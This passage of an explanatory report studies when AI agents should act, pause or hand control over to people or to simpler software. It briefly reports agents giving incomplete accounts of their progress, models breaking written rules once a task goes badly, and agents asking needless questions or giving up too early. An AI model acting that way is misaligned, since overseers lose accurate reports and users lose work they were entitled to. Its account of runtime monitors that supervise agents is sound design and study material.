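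The two tests' conditions hardly overlap, however. The later study gave agents at most 400 tokens per update, a tenth of the smallest budget in the first. Wen and colleagues found that AgileThinker's fast model worked best with at least 2,000 tokens to itself, so with 50 it may have had no room to read the planner's notes and respond. The later study also built AgileThinker from a 4-billion-parameter model, while the original used much larger ones.

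Both results can therefore be right. AgileThinker probably works when a capable model has thousands of tokens between events, and fails when it has a few dozen. Nobody has yet shown that the new training method works with a large model on the original games, and testing this would give a more direct comparison.

### A rescue agent that acts on a cached plan

Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, tried another way to combine speed with planning. Their agent rescues valuable objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. The simulator runs at 30 frames a second, and the researchers advance it to match the agent's thinking time, so an agent that thinks for four seconds lets the fire spread for 120 frames. A fire episode lasts at most 1,500 frames, or 50 seconds, so slow models get very few actions.

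The agent first has a language model write an ordered list of objects to save, and then works through the list without consulting the model at each step. Software compares the current scene with the one the model saw when it made the list. It computes a staleness score by adding up four weighted quantities:

staleness = time passed + agent's movement + changes in the objects + spread of the hazard

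Changes to valuable objects count for more in the score. If the score reaches 0.6, the software discards the list and requests a new one. The designer can measure and adjust this re-planning trigger.

Meanwhile, a second process reviews the agent's current action. The agent carries on unless the reviewer judges the action inappropriate and proposes another. The table shows the average share of the objects' value that each agent saved.

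| Agent | Delay before acting, in seconds | Actions per episode | Value saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.8 | 5 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 25% |
| Simple rules | 0 | 26 | 19% |
| Simple rules with a reviewer | 0 | 27 | 37% |
| Cached plan | 0.4 | 20 | 40% |
| Cached plan with a reviewer | 0.4 | 25 | 44% |

GPT-5 saved more than GPT-3.5 when the simulator paused while the models thought, but GPT-3.5, the older and faster model, saved more when the simulator kept running. GPT-5 also wasted part of one fire episode by repeatedly changing its target, the same instability that hurt models told to plan at every step in Crafter.

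The reviewer added 18 points to the simple rules but only 4 to the cached plan. A second process apparently helps most when the first response is crude. If the stored response is already good, a designer might do better to improve the plan than to add a reviewer.

Some of the cached-plan agent's lead over ordinary GPT-3.5 comes from extra training. The cached-plan agent used versions of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 demonstrations from GPT-5, and that training alone raised an ordinary GPT-3.5 agent from 25% to 35%. It is therefore fairer to compare the cached-plan agent's 44% with 35%. The simulation also makes ordinary agents stand still while they think. A real robot could often continue its last action while thinking, which would narrow the gap further if continuing did no harm.

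### What a faster model would fix

A faster model would avoid many of these failures, because writing more tokens between events has the same effect as slowing the clock. A planner that writes ten times as fast could produce 40,000 tokens in the time it previously took to write 4,000, which would probably raise its score in the Gym from 0.05 to above 0.9. The budget-limited frog would also make fewer logic errors, because it could do more reasoning before each update. These problems would return if developers used the extra speed for longer reasoning or gave the agent a faster task.

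Gaia2 tests the effect of speed in more ordinary work. Agents operate a simulated phone with email, a calendar, a cab service and other apps, and some tasks require them to act within a time window. Froger and colleagues ran GPT-5 on it with different amounts of reasoning.

| GPT-5's reasoning | Ordinary multi-step tasks completed | Time-sensitive tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
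| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks but worse at time-sensitive ones. But Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.1% of the time-sensitive tasks without extended reasoning and 8.5% with it. With reasoning, it wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, which may have offset the added delay.

The 8.5% is also the best time-sensitive score on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, whose newest entry dates from 30 September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do on a phone. But GPT-6 Astra's results in Aggarwal and Welleck's minigames show that the gap between live and paused performance remains.

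Froger and colleagues also repeated the time-sensitive tasks with the clock stopped while the model reasoned. The score of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. About two-thirds of GPT-5's attempts failed even with the clock stopped, so a faster GPT-5 would still have failed most of the tasks. Some tasks called for two actions at almost the same moment, and the software that ran the agents allowed only one at a time. In a conference talk, Froger and colleagues concluded that the models can solve these tasks but fail because they reason too slowly, which is true of about a third of GPT-5's attempts.

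An assessor can use the same comparison on any agent that works in a simulator. Only the failures that disappear when the clock stops are due to delay.

### Losing track of time

An agent can reply quickly without recognising that its time is nearly up. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this by giving two copies of a model four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, including salary, bonus and holidays. The simulation deducted time for their words at a normal speaking pace, and the agents were told this.

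Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that then powered ChatGPT, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the researchers mentioned the deadline only at the start, and in 32% when each message included the number of seconds left. The offers were about equally generous in both versions, but agents that saw the time left were much more likely to accept them.

Given a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, the same agents reached agreement 98% to 100% of the time, so the model could negotiate. A language model can count turns much more easily than it can judge minutes, because every turn appears in its text.

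Model speed explains little of this result. The average negotiation ran to about 630 words, which take more than four minutes to speak, so speaking took up most of the time. When the researchers removed the speaking delay and set a 30-second limit, showing agents the time raised the agreement rate from 1% to 84%. With two minutes or more, nearly every pair reached a deal whether or not they saw the time. Extra speed can therefore hide the problem by making the deadline irrelevant, but it doesn't make the agent better at noticing deadlines that matter.

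It's less clear what the agents were missing. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest only slightly. Telling it at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency worked better than the countdown, even though the message contained no number. This suggests that the agents had trouble turning a number of seconds into a decision to accept. However, a constant instruction to hurry is a poor substitute for a clock, because the agent can't tell from it when it has time to think.

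Telling the agents to estimate the time themselves had mixed effects, as the following deal rates show.

| Model | Deadline given once | Told to estimate the time | Shown the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could apparently keep track of time well enough to benefit, but did so only when told to. The instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini. A designer can't assume that an agent will monitor a deadline just because its instructions mention one, and has to test each model to find the best way to present the time.

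Sehgal and colleagues found a clear improvement from showing agents the time left in only five of the ten model configurations they tested. Several of the others hardly ever reached a deal under any condition, so their sense of time can't be judged. One of these, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, failed because it spent about 2,500 tokens thinking before each message. It made no deals when it couldn't see the time left, while the same model with reasoning turned off made deals in 31% of negotiations. The study also had no human negotiators for comparison, and people without a clock might have missed some of the deadlines too.

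### Re-planning when the world has changed

Agents can also act on stale information when they are not under time pressure. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 227 tasks in which a change partway through spoils the original plan. For example, the price of the cheapest flight may rise just as the agent is about to book it. The change depends on conditions in the simulated world, such as the step the task has reached, and not on how long the model thinks, so a faster model would have no advantage.

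The best model, Claude 4.6 Opus, completed 35% of the tasks. The researchers compared successful and failed attempts and found three recurring mistakes. One was that the agent kept following its old plan, often by calling the same tool again with almost the same inputs. For example, one agent repeatedly tried a route that had become blocked.

In the second, the agent noticed a failure but misread the cause, for instance by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. In the third, it adapted its plan and stopped without checking that the new plan had met the goal. One agent moved resources to where people needed them but never checked whether there were enough.

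Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models all did better here with reasoning turned on, while a Qwen model did about equally well either way. In contrast, more reasoning hurt GPT-5's performance on Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks. A setting that helps an agent recover from a change can also make it miss a deadline, so a designer has to know which situation the agent will face more often. An agent that must handle both needs some way to switch between settings.

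Repeated attempts also helped, though an agent in live work may not get a second try. When the researchers gave three models eight tries at each task and counted a task as solved if any try succeeded, the best model still solved fewer than half of the tasks.

Training reduced these mistakes in a small model. Hui and colleagues took successful attempts at similar tasks and edited out the weak steps, so that each example showed an agent diagnosing the change, rechecking the current state before continuing, and checking the result at the end. Training on these examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's completion rate from 11% to 25%, and further training with rewards raised it to 27%. When the model learned from the unedited attempts instead, it completed 23% of the tasks and used about 33 tool calls per task, compared with 15 when it learned from the edited ones.

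## Finding a state in which the agent can safely stop

An agent that reasons too slowly for its task may still succeed if it can stop the task while it reasons. But stopping has consequences of its own. A driver who brakes to read a map forces the cars behind to brake too. So before a task begins, a designer needs to work out what would happen if the agent stopped at each stage.

### What happens after the agent stops

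Some situations change little while an agent is stopped. A robot lawnmower that halts in the middle of a lawn can stay there all afternoon. A coding agent working on its own copy of a program can stop between any two edits without affecting the people who use the live version.

Other situations get worse at a rate that someone can calculate. A drone that has 12 minutes of battery left and needs 4 minutes to fly home can hover for at most 8. If an agent pauses the program that processes a shop's orders, and 500 new orders arrive each minute, a queue with room for 30,000 fills in an hour. Hovering and pausing are both holding states, but the agent has to know when each one ends and what it will do then.

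Stopping midway is sometimes more dangerous than finishing or never starting. A lorry driver who is unsure about a level crossing should stop before the rails or keep going until the lorry is clear of them, because a train could hit a lorry that stops on the track. An agent moving money between two accounts can also cause harm if it takes the money out of one and stops before paying it into the other. It should think before starting such a step, and once it has started, it should finish the step or undo it.

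One task can include all of these situations. The agent updating the payment servers can stop for any length of time while it is still copying the new software onto a spare machine. Once payments are failing, it loses 20 of them for each minute it waits. If it stops while the update is changing the database, it may leave half the records in a layout the old software can't read and the other half in one the new software can't read.

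### The minimal risk condition

Driverless cars provide the best-documented evidence about stopping, because they stop in public and regulators ask why they stopped. When a sensor fails or the software can't work out how to continue, the software needs a fallback that brings the car to a state engineers call a *minimal risk condition*.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the industry's standard definition of a "minimal risk condition" requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Although the term suggests the lowest possible risk, the manufacturer does not have to show that no safer option existed, so a car that stops in a traffic lane may qualify.

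UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane while a driver sits ready to take over. When the system reaches its limits, the car must alert the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must slow to a stop, normally starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the alert. The regulation therefore fixes in advance how long the car waits for the driver and what it does if the driver never responds.

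A robotaxi has no driver to alert. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers must manage safety systematically, test on computers, tracks and real roads, and keep monitoring their cars after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary in *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). They must also document an argument that the system can safely do all of the driving. The central standard in the January draft, as quoted by the European information site Connected Automated Driving, is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

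A careful driver considers where to stop as well as whether to stop, so a manufacturer should find it hard to meet that standard by showing only that its cars stop. The drafters also seem to have noticed the problem with the old name, since a May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the draft rules with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

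### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise. Koopman reconstructed the next nine seconds from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software classes the collision as a side impact |
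| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

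The software had two stored responses to a collision, an emergency stop and a pull-over to the edge of the road. The car had already stopped when it began the pull-over, which was meant to make everyone safer. Cruise explained that the car pulled over because it had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. An error in its map contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

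Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves again. In the Cruise case, staff connected within five seconds, so a short wait would have blocked one lane for a few moments and might have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian. Their video was slightly delayed, but it showed her landing on the bonnet. One of Cruise's own reports accepted that an attentive human driver would also have stayed put to find out what the car had hit.

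Koopman suggests that Cruise's engineers may have been reacting to fierce public criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic, though he has no direct evidence for this. If he is right, Cruise, like the Navy after the attack on the Stark, corrected one failure in a way that made the opposite failure more likely.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company's description of the defect, which could make a car pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". Koopman used partly redacted reports and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light, so the details that count against the company are probably the most reliable.

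### Waymo's cars in the power cut

Two years later, cars in the same city caused trouble by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

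Waymo had programmed its cars in advance to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, and the car waited for a reply. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that staff usually reply promptly, but that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

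A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. In a hypothetical fleet whose staff can answer 100 requests a minute while 120 arrive, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. Any system in which many agents consult the same few people has this weakness. Cars usually run into difficulty at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at once, so a design that works for one uncertain car can fail for a fleet.

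Waymo counted 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m. when a car in the affected area stopped for at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The company notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

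The city's records, by contrast, probably undercount the incidents, because its staff were too busy to write everything down. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to spend time moving a third out of the way. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

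SFMTA accepts that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Its reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already on the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

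Waymo has since added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests for confirmation. This replaces hundreds of identical requests with one answer. Both changes are sensible, but they are designed for power cuts, and an earthquake or a failed phone network could overload staff with different requests.

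The city wants broader preparation, including emergency plans that companies test with local agencies. At a hearing in March 2026, its fire and emergency departments also recommended feeding their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. Waymo's representative said that he couldn't commit to that at the meeting, as reported in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

### Other stalled cars in 2026

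On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), which draws on a statement by the city's traffic police, reports that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, while others could but were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Software may classify a stopped car as stable while the passengers' situation gets steadily worse.

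A stop that is stable at first can also become worse over time. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, describes Waymo cars that sat in gridlock after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks until some ran out of charge and blocked the road. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in the incident register The Machine Record, adds that tow trucks had to remove some of them. A car with a full battery can wait in a queue for hours, but one with little charge left has to leave early or park somewhere harmless while it still can.

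These cases show that companies can't prepare a response for everything. By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The fallback for unscripted situations therefore needs as much testing as the scripts. The cases don't show that driverless cars stop badly more often than human drivers do, since nobody collects comparable figures for people who stall or freeze at a junction.

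### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers use *runtime assurance* to limit the damage a capable but unpredictable program can do while still letting it do most of the work. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known design, Simplex, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s.

In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it will always act safely. A second controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A monitor switches control between the two.

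Before the complex controller performs each action, the monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If so, it allows the action. Otherwise, it blocks the action and hands control to the simple controller, which can still succeed because the action has not happened yet. The monitor only needs to determine whether recovery would remain possible, not whether the action is a good idea.

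The handover has to come earlier than it might seem. Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for the edge of a loading dock at its top speed of 2 metres per second. It brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor checks its position every half-second, and the brakes take another half-second to respond. The robot covers a metre during each of those delays, so the monitor must hand over as soon as a check finds the robot within

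2 + 1 + 1 = 4 metres

of the edge. If it hands over at 2 metres, the robot will still be moving at about 1.4 metres per second when it goes over.

The calculation also depends on the monitor's assumptions about the world being correct. If a wet floor made the brakes half as effective, a robot that would have stopped exactly at the edge on a dry floor would go over it at 1.4 metres per second, even though the monitor had followed its rule correctly. A wider margin guards against this, but it makes the robot stop more often when nothing is wrong.

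The simple controller can also be wrong for the situation. On a runway, the tested response changes from stopping to taking off at V1. Cruise's software could have made an emergency stop, but it misclassified the collision and selected the pull-over, dragging a pedestrian. The car stopped only when a separate check detected that it wasn't moving as it should. That check relied on the behaviour of the wheels, so it worked even though the software had lost track of the pedestrian. Without it, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A monitor is most useful when it relies on different information from the system it supervises.

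Designers of software agents can use the same arrangement, with a language model as the complex controller and a short, well-tested program as the simple one. Suppose the update to the payment servers will change the database in three minutes, and halting the installation on every server takes one minute. The monitor has to order the halt within two minutes unless someone has approved the change. It should order the halt even if the agent reports that it has nearly finished its diagnosis.

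Defining "recoverable" is the hard part. Designers can calculate a robot's stopping distance, but they have no formula for whether a company can recover from a deleted file or a misleading email to its customers. They have to rely on cruder checks, such as whether a backup exists, whether anyone has recently restored data from it, and whether the agent can still cancel what it has ordered.

### Checkpoints and reversible steps

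A *checkpoint* is a saved state that an agent can return to. It gives the agent a place to stop even after things have gone wrong. An agent that rewrites a company's website can save a copy before each change and restore the last copy that worked.

A checkpoint can restore only what it saved. Restoring yesterday's copy of a shop's database brings back a deleted price list, but it also erases today's orders and can't unsend emails the agent has sent to customers. Someone also has to test the restoration, because an agent may be wrong about whether it will work, as Replit's coding agent was.

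A designer can often remove a dangerous halfway point. Most databases let a program group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops after taking money out of one account but before putting it into another, the database cancels the withdrawal. When the steps involve separate companies, no single database can do this, but the designer can pair each step with another that reverses it, such as a refund for a payment. This is weaker protection, because the refund may fail or take days.

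The order of the steps also affects whether an agent can stop safely. Suppose an agent is booking a trip that needs a hotel room and a non-refundable flight. If it buys the flight first and then finds that every hotel is full, its user has paid for a useless ticket. If it first reserves a room with free cancellation, it can stop to think or ask a question before buying the flight, and the user can still cancel for free. An agent that leaves the irreversible step until last can change the plan for longer and knows more when it commits.

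### Asking a person who may not answer

Just before an irreversible step is a good time for an agent to ask for approval, but the person may be asleep, busy or answering many other agents. The request therefore needs a deadline and a default action if no one replies, as in the UN rule for cars with a driver.

Suppose an agent notices at 3 a.m. that a company's storage will be full in 40 minutes, and deleting old customer files would solve the problem. It could message the engineer on call and give her 25 minutes to reply. Meanwhile it could compress log files, which gains a little time and is easy to undo. If she hasn't answered by the deadline, the agent could block new uploads. Customers would be annoyed, but nobody would lose data. The deadline is 25 minutes rather than 40 because the agent needs time to carry out this default action, just as the warehouse robot needs room to brake.

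Silence should not count as permission to delete the files. The default should be an action the company can reverse, even if it is less convenient. If the engineer approves the deletion half an hour late, the agent should check that her answer still applies. She may have assumed that last night's backup worked, and by then the agent may know that it failed.

Asking too often also causes problems. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars, and they became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. A person who receives dozens of routine requests a day may also start approving them without reading them. Designers can reduce both problems by letting agents take reversible steps without asking and combining identical questions from several agents into one.

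### What Claude's constitution says about stopping

Anthropic gives similar advice in Claude's constitution. Because waiting for human input on a long task can waste a lot of time, it asks Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and working on something else in the meantime. It also asks Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone. Anthropic says that pausing for confirmation is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

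Anthropic also says that Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because an unfinished action can do more harm than either completing it or never beginning. Similarly, a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline to perform it rather than stop halfway through.

The comparison suits bank transfers and database changes better than most office work. A coding agent with its own copy of a program can stop halfway through without hurting anyone, so it has little reason to continue a task it has come to doubt. Doubts also often arise only once the work is under way. An agent that followed the surgeon's example too literally could continue anyway, like the pilots who flew on into bad weather. It needs instead to find the nearest point where it can stop cleanly, and a designer can make such points common by using checkpoints and transactions.

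The guidance also relies on Claude to recognise which actions are destructive, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. A company that needs a pause before every deletion should therefore enforce it with software, as it should other fixed limits on an agent's behaviour.

### Making a holding state for the payment servers

Sometimes an agent has no safe state to stop in but can create one. At 200 failures a minute, the payment agent's five-minute diagnosis loses 1,000 payments to save an expected 600. Suppose most of the failures come from a new instalment feature, and the engineers have built a switch to turn it off. Turning the feature off cuts the failures to 20 a minute. Five minutes of diagnosis then loses only 100 payments, so the pause saves an expected 500 overall.

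The switch has to work quickly. If it takes a minute, another 200 payments fail before it takes effect, and the overall saving falls to 300. If diagnosis also leads the agent to reject a correct rollback one time in ten, the expected gain from diagnosis falls from 600 payments to 360, and the overall saving falls to 60. At that error rate, the pause would not be worthwhile if the switch took two minutes.

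Turning off the feature also does some harm. If 30 customers a minute would have paid in instalments and now give up, turning it off for five minutes loses another 150 sales. With a switch that works instantly and a diagnosis that never rejects a correct rollback, the pause still saves 350 sales. But the agent could easily overlook the customers who give up when it makes this calculation, because they don't appear in the count of failed payments.

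Switching the feature off also gives the agent evidence about the cause. If failures fall sharply right away, the new software was causing most of them, and a fault at a bank or in the network is a less likely explanation. The drop doesn't show whether the old software can work with the changed database. A rollback would go wrong if it can't, so the agent should spend its five minutes finding out.

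## Writing and testing the rule for an agent

The designer of the payment agent can now put its time limits, stored responses and holding states into one rule. Each column of the table covers one kind of failure. The figures continue the earlier example, so a real company would need its own.

| | Slow failure | Fast failure | Database changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10 to 71 payments fail in a minute | 72 or more fail in a minute | 10 or more fail in a minute, and the database change has begun or is under a minute away |
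| Time available | Until a minute before the database change, or longer once the update has halted | Too little for a diagnosis | None until all servers match the database |
| Stored response | Halt the update, then restore the old version if diagnosis gives no answer | Halt the update and restore the old version | Finish the database change and the update |
| Pause allowed? | Yes, once the update has halted | Only if turning off instalments slows the losses enough | Yes, once the update has finished |
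| Holding state | Update halted partway | Update halted, instalments off | All servers on the new version, instalments off |
| Longest pause | 5 minutes | 5 minutes with instalments off, otherwise none | 10 minutes for each engineer called |
| What reopens the plan | Failures reach 72 a minute, or both versions fail equally often | Failures don't start to fall within 2 minutes of a rollback | An engineer replies |
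| Who is told | Engineer on call, by message | Engineer on call, by phone, once the rollback has started | Engineer on call, by phone, at once |

### What each entry does

The trigger counts payments that fail because of a system error and ignores those that a bank declines. If up to five such errors a minute are normal, a trigger of ten allows for a minute with more errors than usual. The limit of 72 is the break-even rate for a five-minute diagnosis. The last column starts a minute before the database change because the agent needs that long to halt the update.

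In a slow failure, the agent's deadline is the database change, because a rollback after that may be unsafe. Halting the update removes the deadline, so the agent has to halt the update before diagnosing anything.

Under the stored response in the last column, the agent finishes installing software it suspects, because stopping could do more harm. If the old version can't read the new database, stopping would disable the 60 servers that still run it, which handle about 600 payments a minute. If the new version is at fault, finishing the update raises failures from 20 a minute to about 50.

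In a fast failure, the agent may pause only if it can first create a holding state. Software counts the failing payments that don't involve instalments. If there are fewer than 42 a minute, it turns the instalment feature off and lets the agent diagnose the failure. The limit is 42 instead of 72 because about 30 customers a minute would give up if they couldn't pay in instalments.

A timer outside the language model enforces the longest pause. If the model has no answer after five minutes, the software restores the old version, so rollback is the default action. In the last column, the timer calls another engineer whenever ten minutes pass without a reply.

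The entries that reopen the plan cover cases where the situation changes or the agent has misread it. If failures start at 20 a minute and double every minute, they pass 72 in the third minute. The agent then rolls back after about 140 failed payments, instead of the 620 there would have been if it had used its full five minutes. If both versions fail equally often, a rollback won't help. The two-minute check applies to every rollback, including one that follows a diagnosis. If failures haven't started to fall by then, the agent must look for another cause and may not run the same rollback again.

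The engineer also needs to know what the agent has already done. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,149 requests for help that coding agents wrote when a fault blocked their work. Nearly all named the fault and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. The payment agent's message should therefore have a required field for what the agent has changed and checked.

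A separate program should handle the counting, halting, timing and rolling back, so that the language model only has to do the diagnosis. Models can follow explicit rules well. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models with written rules about when to act and when to ask a user chose correctly at least 97% of the time. But the models in *PropensityBench* often broke a written rule once the task went badly, so the payment company shouldn't rely on an instruction alone.

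### A failure the table handles badly

Suppose that every minute the new version makes 20 payments fail and charges another 50 customers twice. The software records the double charges as successful payments, so it classifies the problem as a slow failure and allows five minutes for diagnosis, during which 250 customers pay twice. If the new version charged customers twice but made no payments fail, the trigger would never go off.

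The company could add a trigger that compares the money taken with the value of the orders. That would catch this fault, but only because someone thought of it. The rule measures harm by counting failed payments, so it will work badly for any harm that doesn't show up in that count.

### Eight kinds of test case

A tester can set each of the quick test's three conditions (time, stakes and familiarity) high or low, which gives eight kinds of case.

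In the payment agent example, either 20 or 200 payments fail each minute, and a wrong rollback loses either 1,000 or 10,000. A rollback is right 95% of the time in a familiar failure and 60% of the time in an unfamiliar one. As before, five minutes of diagnosis catches every wrong rollback but also rejects one correct rollback in ten, which loses 3,000 payments. The table gives the better choice in each case and the average number of payments that pausing to diagnose would save or lose.

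| Failure | A wrong rollback loses | 20 failures a minute | 200 failures a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 payments | Act (a pause loses 335) | Act (a pause loses 1,235) |
| Familiar | 10,000 payments | Pause (saves 115) | Act (a pause loses 785) |
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 payments | Pause (saves 120) | Act (a pause loses 780) |
| Unfamiliar | 10,000 payments | Pause (saves 3,720) | Pause (saves 2,820) |

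If turning off instalments doesn't help, an agent following the written rule pauses in every case with 20 failures a minute and acts in every case with 200. This is the right choice in six of the eight cases. The agent pauses needlessly when the failure is familiar and slow and a wrong rollback would do little harm, which loses 335 payments on average. It acts too soon when the failure is unfamiliar and fast and a wrong rollback would do great harm, which loses 2,820.

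The designer should first fix the mistake that loses more payments. For example, the software could allow a pause at 200 failures a minute if the error messages match no past incident and nobody has tested a rollback on the current database. A program can check both conditions quickly. The designer should give less weight to the two cases where a pause saves only 115 or 120 payments, because a small change in the estimates would make pausing the worse choice.

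The three factors have to vary independently, or the tester won't know which one the agent responded to. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) had 27 trainee pilots deal with a stall in a familiar single-engine simulator and another 25 deal with an engine failure in a less familiar twin-engine one. They concluded that familiarity softens the effect of an urgent event. But the aircraft, the emergency and the pilots all changed together, so any of these could explain the difference.

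Even a careful test designer can accidentally change two things at once. Pochampally wrote pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent could undo an action. A later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also differed in some other way. Without those pairs, the apparent effect of higher stakes on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shrank from 42 percentage points to 12.

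### Counting the two errors separately

In any test case, an agent either acts or pauses, and either choice can be right or wrong. The following results are invented, for two agents that each faced 100 cases of each kind, 800 in all.

| Outcome | Hasty agent | Hesitant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acted rightly | 400 | 320 |
| Acted when it should have paused | 80 | 0 |
| Paused rightly | 320 | 400 |
| Paused when it should have acted | 0 | 80 |
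| Share right | 90% | 90% |

Both agents score 90%, but one should pause more often and the other less often. The average score also depends on the mix of cases. If 95 of every 100 real incidents call for an immediate rollback, an agent that never pauses will score 95% and still fail every case that needed thought.

Real agents show the same pattern. Pochampally compared ten models' decisions with those of three student judges. Two Gemini models each agreed with the judges about whether to act in about 76% of cases, but their errors differed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20% of the cases where the judges would have held back, and held back in 29% of the cases where the judges would have acted. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 25% and 24%.

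A crude rule can also score well. One that mostly checked for risky words agreed with the judges more often than eight of the ten models did, although Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios. Its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so the features that should have mattered usually had no effect on it. The judges are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other only moderately.

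*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures needless and missed questions separately. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary questions that it asked. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40% for precision and 49% for recall, so it asked many needless questions and missed about half of the necessary ones.

Discouraging an agent from persisting too long can make it give up too early. Chen and colleagues gave coding agents a tool for handing a problem to a person. When the fault needed outside help, the share of runs that used up their allowance of steps fell from 34% to 7%. But in ten runs the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and it failed all ten tasks. A test with only lasting faults would have missed this harm.

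The right fix also depends on the model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate their own accuracy and make decisions they should escalate to a person, while others underestimate it and escalate decisions they could have handled. An instruction to be more careful would help the overconfident models but make the underconfident ones worse.

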